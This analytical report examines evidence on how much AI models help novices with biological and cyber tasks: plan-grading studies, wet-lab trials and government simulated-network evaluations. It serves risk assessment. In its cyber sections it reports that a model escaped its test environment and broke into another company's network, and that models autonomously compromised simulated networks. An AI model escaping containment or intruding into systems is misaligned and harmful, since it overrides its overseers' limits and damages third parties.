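With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. Some of the gain in completeness may not reflect better knowledge, because, as OpenAI points out, models write long, detailed answers, whereas people who search the web don't always record every detail they find.

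OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. Researchers who make many comparisons will probably find some large differences by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, the threshold would be 0.001. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. The AI critic Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should have run only that test, because whether the model makes people more accurate was the obvious question from the start.

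Marcus has a good point about the main question, but statistical significance would not show that a gain of 0.88 points matters. The scoring makes this hard to judge because a participant who missed an early step earned nothing for correct later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that someone who made one early error could therefore score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. The first person might need far less help than the second, perhaps only a single correction.

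### Developers' own trials

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety tests, describes a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

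The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gives the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every participant made critical failures, but that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer.

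Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. It considered 2.53 too close to the lower figure to rule out danger, which contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. But with so few people, the ratio is very uncertain. The internet group's average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If its true average were 12%, a score of 63% would be more than 5 times as high, and if it were 38%, only about 1.7 times.

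The thresholds are also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the rubric stops at 100%. Anthropic has not published the rubric, so outsiders can't check what the points represent. The ratio between two scores depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose Deloitte had added 25 points that everybody earned to a 100-point rubric. With the same plans, the scores would have been 40% and about 70%, and the uplift would have fallen from 2.5 times to less than 1.8 times.

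Anthropic presents its result as an important update to RAND's finding and says that models had improved greatly since 2023. They had, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had hindered RAND's teams, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

Few developers seem to have run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven developers, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. The table appears to omit older models, since it leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 study and an uplift trial for Meta's Llama 3 that Ho and Berg report.

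Anthropic's later trials reportedly tested people with more training. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the reported uplift was 1.97 times among biologists with PhDs. The participants and the task differed from those in the Opus 4 trial, and people who already score well without a model have less room to multiply their score, so this figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was less helpful than Opus 4.

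In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. Accounts of the virology scores differ. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card's evaluations, gives 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for an "agentic" version of Mythos Preview, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Another account gives 0.37 without the model and 0.64 with it, or about 1.7 times. The two pairs may describe different groups or ways of using the model. *Section 2* also reports that participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best plans were reportedly not fully workable.

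The focus has since moved further towards experts. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic already treated the model as capable of helping with known weapons. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

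### When a plan can stand in for the work

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to have strokes can take years, so researchers often measure blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, an outcome that is easier to measure and stands in for the one that matters. It is a good surrogate because trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

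Other surrogates have failed badly. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. More than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

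A plan is a good surrogate only if an improvement in people's plans predicts an improvement in what they complete. It isn't enough that people who write better plans usually finish more of the work.

In the two-factor model, an increase in sound plans may or may not lead to more successes. Suppose 100 people in a thousand write a sound plan and 10 of them carry it out. A language model then doubles the number of sound plans to 200. If the extra hundred people are as good at the practical work as the original hundred, 20 people will succeed. But if the extra hundred all fail at the same later step, the number of successes will still be 10.

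We have some reason to expect the extra hundred to do worse. Without AI, many people who can write a sound plan learned how by doing similar work, so the plan is also a sign of practical skill. Someone who gets the plan from a model may have none of that experience. The link between good plans and finished work could therefore be strong among people without a model but much weaker among those with one.

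Plan scores can also underestimate the benefit. A plan that describes what each stage should look like when it has gone well may help a beginner carry out the steps as well as know what they are. The number of completions could then more than double.

A rubric score also differs from the chance that a plan is sound. In the Opus 4 trial, every participant's plan had critical failures. If a critical failure means the plan would not work, nobody in either group had a sound plan. The chance of success in the two-factor model would then be zero for both groups, even though one scored 25% and the other 63%.

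A plan with fewer failures is still closer to working, and the chance of a sound plan can rise faster than the score improves. If critical failures occur independently, the chance that a plan has none is roughly e^(−m), where m is the average number per plan. The reported average of 6.6 failures for Opus 4.6 would give a chance of about 0.14%, and the average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview would give about 1.4%, which is ten times as high but still very low. These figures are only an illustration, because real failures probably cluster when one misunderstanding spoils several parts of a plan.

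To test whether plans are a good surrogate for carrying out the work, researchers could ask people to plan a harmless project, grade the plans and then have the same people attempt it. They would need to repeat this with several models and tasks, because a single trial can't show whether gains in completions rise with gains in plan scores. If they do, a plan study alone might be enough to assess the next model.

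Developers don't yet have this evidence. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in its tests translates into real uplift and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, where success also depends on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift, but it used an earlier model and basic laboratory tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in the Opus 4 trial would carry over to a laboratory.

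### What plan studies do well

Plan studies are much faster than hands-on ones. Anthropic's participants needed at most two days, compared with eight weeks for the 2025 laboratory trial. A developer can therefore repeat a plan study before releasing each new model. If it keeps the same task, rubric and kind of participant, it can learn whether the new model helps more than the last one, even if nobody knows how scores relate to success in doing the actual work.

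Studies that grade written plans are also cheaper because they don't need a laboratory. But OpenAI found that paying participants, developing software and keeping the work secure still required a considerable budget.

Since participants don't make anything, researchers can ask about the dangerous task itself, while a hands-on study has to use a harmless substitute. Some danger remains, because every study teaches its participants something about the subject. OpenAI checked participants for criminal records and recruited as few as it could without spoiling the study.

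A poor result in a plan study is usually easier to interpret than a good one. If people using a model can't produce a plan that would work even if experts carried it out, they still need a better plan, however skilled they are at the practical work. Ho and Berg similarly argue that a low score on a question-and-answer test is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous.

This reassurance is weaker when a study has few participants. If none of ten participants writes a workable plan, the true share of people who could do so might still be as high as 26%. And if the model mostly refuses to answer, the study can show that the refusals work, but not that the model would be no help to someone who gets past them.

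Even a large study that grades written plans and uses an unrestricted model can miss some kinds of help. A model that writes poor plans might still be good at diagnosing failures, but the study wouldn't detect this because its participants don't attempt the work.

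## What happens when novices with AI have to do the laboratory work?

Hands-on studies are rare because they are slow to run. The largest public one so far took four people more than a year, according to a co-author's account for METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems.

### A pilot with ten people

For the pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of the laboratory who had never done biological bench work. Each had two attempts to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein, which takes about three days. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials. They randomly assigned five people to use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

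On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with o1 completed the work but only one of the four remaining people without it did. Everyone who completed the second day also completed the third. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt. That makes four with o1 and two without it, although the paper gives the total without it as three.

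With so few people, chance could easily explain the first-attempt result. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, there would be about a 26% chance (55/210) that at least three of them were in the o1 group.

The pilot also didn't separate the model's help from human help. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing a better prompt. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since people without AI could mostly complete it, but they acknowledged that the expert's help may have made it look easier than it was.

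The observations of how people used the models are more informative than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers also found speech and video distracting and mostly went back to text. Switching to o1 seemed to stop the references to nonexistent buttons, but some participants complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

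Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that people differ too much for such studies to rely on statistical significance, and that researchers should concentrate on recording where and how an AI system helps. They also recommended choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because AI can provide little uplift if most people succeed without it.

### The Active Site trial

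Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial with 153 people from the Boston area, run by the non-profit Active Site. Most participants were undergraduates and half were in a biological field, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 156 hours each, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

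Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The companies' safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the two groups started with similar experience.

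The five tasks stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- growing human cells
- joining pieces of DNA
- producing a virus that doesn't cause disease
- measuring the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample

The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three tasks.

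Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a procedure and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody could help them. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

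### Few people finished

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change this result considerably. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

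A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few finished, the actual power was much lower. The researchers calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

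The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise novices' success rate to anywhere near 40%, but only weak evidence that they didn't double it. It also shows a problem with the advice from Los Alamos. A task that almost nobody in the control group can finish leaves plenty of room for uplift, but if almost nobody in the group with AI can finish it either, the trial needs many more people to detect a difference.

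### Where the models seemed to help

More people completed the separate tasks, so those results are easier to compare. In cell culture, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through several transfers to fresh containers, which requires keeping out microbes and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Of the 77 people with language models, 53 succeeded (69%), compared with 42 of the 76 without (55%). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

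The p-value for the difference in success was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, and a test that also allowed for harm would give p-values about twice as large. They also compared the groups on four tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, because they considered each task a distinct skill. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would have been 0.0125, which neither result meets. The earlier success is some further evidence that the models helped, though it comes from the same people doing the same task.

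The success of the group without models matters as much as the difference between the groups. People usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor, yet more than half of these beginners learned enough from the internet to succeed within eight weeks. So ordinary students without a teacher could do at least one task that depends heavily on somatic knowledge, provided that they had a good laboratory and could keep trying.

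Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people's abilities. They estimated that access to models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it was above 1. They chose this analysis to make better use of the small numbers after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

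The estimate of 1.4 applies to a single task. If models gave the same gain on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. But the same analysis estimated a factor of only 1.32 for the actual sequence of core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Small gains multiply only if the model helps at every stage, and one of the core tasks showed no gain.

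Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of joining the DNA. For each task, the estimated probability that people with models tend to get further was between 81% and 96%.

The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step has completed the first five, so a few extra people starting a task can put their group ahead at every step. The researchers had also set one halfway mark for each task in advance, and the group with models did better on these marks in every task except virus production. Getting further probably makes a person more likely to finish eventually, but the number of steps reached is still a proxy for finishing.

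### How the novices used the models

People with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded at least one image. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than text can. However, the survey measured what people found helpful, and a learner may remember a video of a movement better than the conversation with a model that told her to look it up.

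Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so hard work alone probably doesn't explain the users' growing disappointment.

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between success in cell culture and either the amount of text people exchanged with the models or the number of images they uploaded. This is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. If so, the heaviest users would include both people who used the models well and people who needed the most help.

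The models were far better at answering test questions than one would expect from the trial. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But specialists wrote those questions and included relevant details and technical terms that a novice's own questions may lack.

Novices don't get the full benefit of a model's ability even when the whole task is on paper. Hindustan Times reports that on the same kind of virology questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with language models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The comparison isn't exact, because the novices may have used weaker models than the ones that scored highest. But it suggests that a lack of practical skill was not the only thing that limited the novices in the laboratory.

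### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The 77 were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models |
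|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do, and the virologists were furthest out. They thought that nearly a third of beginners could manage with only the internet, although people who have spent years learning a skill might be expected to exaggerate its difficulty. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, or imagined the beginners with clearer instructions than the trial gave them. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the others could also be partly chance.

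The virologists expected the smallest relative gain from AI. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues later estimated a gain of close to a third from the combined tasks. The virologists may therefore have judged the effect of the models most accurately, even though they overestimated the novices more than any other group did.

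Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

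When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without them did, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk. This makes sense if they thought most of the risk came from other sources, such as accidents or people who already had the skills.

### Wrong advice or missing skill?

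The trial's results don't show whether novices failed because they lacked the skill to carry out good instructions from the models or because the instructions were wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, examined this in November 2026 by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

They concentrated on the task of joining DNA. Participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces would fit together and which method would join them before doing the work at the bench. Making that choice requires no manual skill, only comparing sequences of letters on a computer, so a language model should have been able to help.

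In the original records, 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. It looked as though most people had a sound plan but failed at the laboratory work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination. Four of the 33 with the right combination had used an unsuitable method, which left 29 people whose approach could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 20% of all 60.

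| Records used | Had a workable approach | Succeeded, of those who did | Succeeded, of all 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials requested | 56 of 77 (73%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 16% |
| Materials and method used | 29 of 77 (38%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 16% |

The two middle columns correspond to the two factors in the simple model of a plan followed by its execution. Their product is 16% in both rows because nobody disputes how many people succeeded. Execution was by far the main obstacle judging by the requests, but planning and execution were about equally large obstacles judging by the notebooks.

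This affects how much we should expect better advice to help. Suppose a model had given everyone a workable approach, and they had then succeeded at the bench at the same rate as the people who already had one. If that rate were 21%, successes would have risen from 12 to 16 or 17. If it were 41%, they would have risen to about 32.

The second figure is probably too high, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest. If the other 48 people had also received correct advice but succeeded only half as often as the 29, there would have been about 22 successes in total. The 41% is also uncertain because it is based on only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 59%.

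Wrong choices at this stage also limited the trial's main result. Nobody could complete all three core tasks without joining the DNA, so at most 12 people with models could have succeeded, and four of them did. If 32 had joined the DNA and the same share, a third, had completed the other two tasks, about 11 of the 77 people with models (14%) would have completed all three. That would have been twice the internet group's rate, but the trial might still have failed to detect the difference.

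Other evidence also suggests that the models gave poor advice. Hong and colleagues reported that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than people without models, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

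Participants may have made some of the wrong choices because they misread good advice or gave the model too little information. The models did much worse with poor questions, so a more knowledgeable user might have got the right answer from the same model.

The reanalysis explains the low success rate of the people with models better than it explains the lack of uplift, because it doesn't cover the internet group. That group faced the same puzzle and joined the DNA at least as often, but without a matching breakdown we don't know whether they chose better or did the lab work better. Rodriguez and colleagues also did the reanalysis after the trial had ended, and the breakdown concerns only one task. Virus production proved much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected, and lack of manual skill may have been the main problem there.

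Still, the results on the two tasks are the opposite of what the usual argument about skill would lead us to expect. Most of the novices learned to keep cells alive, which takes practice and a trained eye, and the models seem to have helped them. Far fewer completed the task that began with a factual question, which the models often answered incorrectly.

### Newer models and other users

Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find greater uplift, since models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. The forecasters expected little change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But they made those predictions before the reanalysis. If much of the failure came from wrong advice, the success rate could rise faster than they expected, because developers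 can correct a model's advice much faster than a novice can learn a skill.

No public hands-on trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models yet, though developers have continued to publish tests of the models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and the results of failed experiments. These tasks are closer to what a novice needs help with than questions that supply all the details. But the model receives the data directly, so the test can't show whether a novice would have collected usable data or acted correctly on the answer.

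The trials also provide little evidence about people with more training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but all their participants had little experience. A trained biologist might have spotted the wrong DNA pieces at once, or asked the model a question that produced the right ones. But she might also have needed the model less. Neither trial included such people, so we can't tell which effect would be larger.

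Everyone in the Active Site trial worked alone. A team could have given the DNA puzzle to its best programmer and the cell culture to its most careful lab worker, and its members could have caught one another's mistakes. Some of the nine people who completed all three tasks might have been very useful to such a team. But a team also has to coordinate its work, and the trial didn't test whether a model can help with that.

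In other ways, the participants had it easier than someone working in secret. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so they didn't have to buy anything, set up equipment or avoid attention. They also never had to use the product of one task in the next, so the trial measured only whether people could learn the separate stages and didn't test whether they could combine them.

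Other rules made the work harder than it would be in real life. Participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, ask another person a question or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined person could do. They also had only ordinary chatbots, and Hong and colleagues mention newer AI tools for biology that make fewer errors in analysing DNA. Such a tool might have prevented many of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, since 31 of the 60 people who requested materials made a wrong choice that they could have made correctly using only a computer.

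## Why does the barrier shrink when a task is carried out in software?

A computer can carry out the instructions in a program directly, while a recipe needs a person to follow it. If a task happens entirely on a computer, an AI agent (a language model connected to tools) can write an instruction and carry it out in one step. Nobody has to learn the skill from the model, so most of the difficulties of teaching a person through text disappear.

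### The skill stays in the system

Suppose a museum volunteer who can't program wants to rename 4,000 photographs by date. An agent writes a short program and runs it, and the computer reports that 12 files contain no date. The agent reads the report, changes the program to put those files in a separate folder, and runs it again. All this takes a minute or two.

In the soldering example, the learner had to notice the fault, describe it and hold the iron steady. In software, the model receives the computer's report directly as text, and the task requires no manual skill. The model still has to work out what went wrong, but it can test a guess in seconds.

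The volunteer has learned nothing about programming, so a test of her own skill would show no improvement, and she will need the agent again next time. Yet she has gained a lot by the usual measure of uplift, which is what a person can get done. If know-how is ability, as Noë argued, the agent knows how to rename the photographs and she doesn't. This is why Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI and hacking, treats the whole system as the source of risk, including the model, its tools and its freedom to act without asking.

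In the two-factor model, the chance of carrying out the plan now depends mainly on the agent, so a beginner and a trained person who give it the same instruction should do about equally well. The trained person may still choose a better instruction and is more likely to notice a mistake that produces no error message, such as 300 photographs with the wrong year.

Quick retries make long tasks much easier. In Olvera's example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%. If an agent can try each step up to five times, can tell whether it worked, and loses nothing by failing, each step's chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The chance of completing all seven is then about 80%. A laboratory worker could retry steps too, but each attempt might take days and use up her materials.

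An agent can also repeat the entire task. If each run has an independent 30% chance of success, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. But a model that lacks an ability the task requires will fail every time.

Skill in a software system is also easy to copy. Collins's laser builders had to learn from people who had already built a laser, but a model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

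### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds simulated company networks and records how far a model gets when told to attack them. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

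A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same network in 6 of 10 runs. This difference could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would have at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

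Both networks were poorly protected, and AISI's specialists had planted weaknesses in them. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

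| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Engadget reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are too few to show that the model almost never fails. Its true success rate could be as low as 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

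AISI also said that the two Astra models had done "original and experimental security research" by themselves, which it had not seen before (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). This matters because on a computer, a model can discover by experiment a detail that no one has written down. In Zero Energy, the model had to find a route that the designers had not deliberately put there.

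These tests measure what the system can do, not uplift, because AISI set the goals itself and didn't compare people with and without a model. A novice might give worse instructions or fail to obtain the access that AISI provided. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, for example, the model began with a foothold inside the network. But a novice wouldn't need to know how to carry out the attack, because the model did that without human help.

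### Attacks on real networks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model for espionage. Booz Allen calls this the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI", and says AI can now do much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Booz Allen is a consultancy that works on cyber defence, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat, but the campaign took place outside a laboratory.

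People who run a large espionage campaign are probably not beginners, so the case is better evidence that skilled attackers can delegate most of their work than that an unskilled person could have run the campaign. Delegation can still make skilled attackers much more dangerous, because a specialist who makes only the important decisions can attack several organisations at once. A small group could then do what used to take a large one.

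An incident in July 2026 involved even less human skill. Booz Allen reports that a model found previously unknown weaknesses in software, escaped from its test environment and broke into the working network of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human attacker guided the work, so the skill must have been in the system.

More recent attacks are harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post reports that separate "AI-assisted" attacks have targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. But the term covers anything from writing a convincing email to carrying out a whole intrusion, so these reports don't show how much skill the attackers needed.

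### What remains hard

AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards and against networks that nobody was defending. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

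Defenders weaken both of the agent's main advantages. The agent can see at once whether a command has worked, but not whether anyone has noticed it. The security team might watch quietly for a day before cutting off access, so the agent could keep making the same mistake, like the potter whose bowls crack in the kiln days later.

Retries also become risky when a failure can alert defenders. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut it out for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. With unlimited retries and no risk of being shut out, it would almost certainly succeed eventually. The risk of detection protects a particular organisation much better than it protects everybody, because an attacker who doesn't mind which organisation he gets into can try another after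 being shut out of one.

There is less evidence about unfamiliar systems. A model is trained on a lot of text about common software, but possibly none about a control system that one factory built for itself. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure didn't show how well it could attack the equipment. The newer version's success in May is more encouraging for an attacker, but it was on only one simulated plant.

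An attacker also has to choose a target, judge whether a stolen document is worth anything and decide when to stop. AISI's tests don't measure this judgement, because each test has a clear goal and ends when the model reaches it. A real attacker might not find out for months whether a decision was good, so neither he nor the model can learn from quick retries. An experienced team therefore still has an advantage over a beginner with the same model, especially when the team's goal is more specific than causing damage.

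### Biology tasks on a computer

Some of the work in biology also happens on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices. Ten, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between using language models and only the internet. The other 47 knew some programming and had studied science or engineering. Each typically did one long programming task, with or without models. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

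Zhang and colleagues estimate that the models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4, raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right rather than the probabilities. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without, which is still a large gain.

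Even with models, novices answered more than four in five questions wrong. The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with a chatbot's help, argues that the headline figure hides this low competence. However, the questions were hard and the marking was strict. In several of the tests, an answer counted as correct only if it picked out every true statement from a list. On the virology troubleshooting questions, where novices with models outscored the experts, novices without models scored only 5%.

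Zhang and colleagues report that novices with language models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This was partly because the novices had more time, up to an hour and a half on most of the written tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the novices had also tested language models before, so they may have used them better than most beginners would.

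The largest gain came in a programming task, where people with models averaged 78% and people without them 17%. This fits the idea that models help most when they can write the solution themselves, although only about 15 people did each programming task. In another long task, on designing a virus, people with models scored slightly lower (53% versus 58%). Everyone had received the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of the models' advantage, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

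Besides the virus design task, the study included a test on practical problems in working with human pathogens. *Novice Uplift?* therefore goes too far in saying that only the virus design task resembled dangerous work, and that the study thus offers little evidence about weapons. But answering a question on the pathogen test correctly is still much less than completing the laboratory work.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On questions about molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On another set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 61% and novices using them scored 42%. More than four in five of the people with models tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking can make an answer worse if the person checking knows less than the model.

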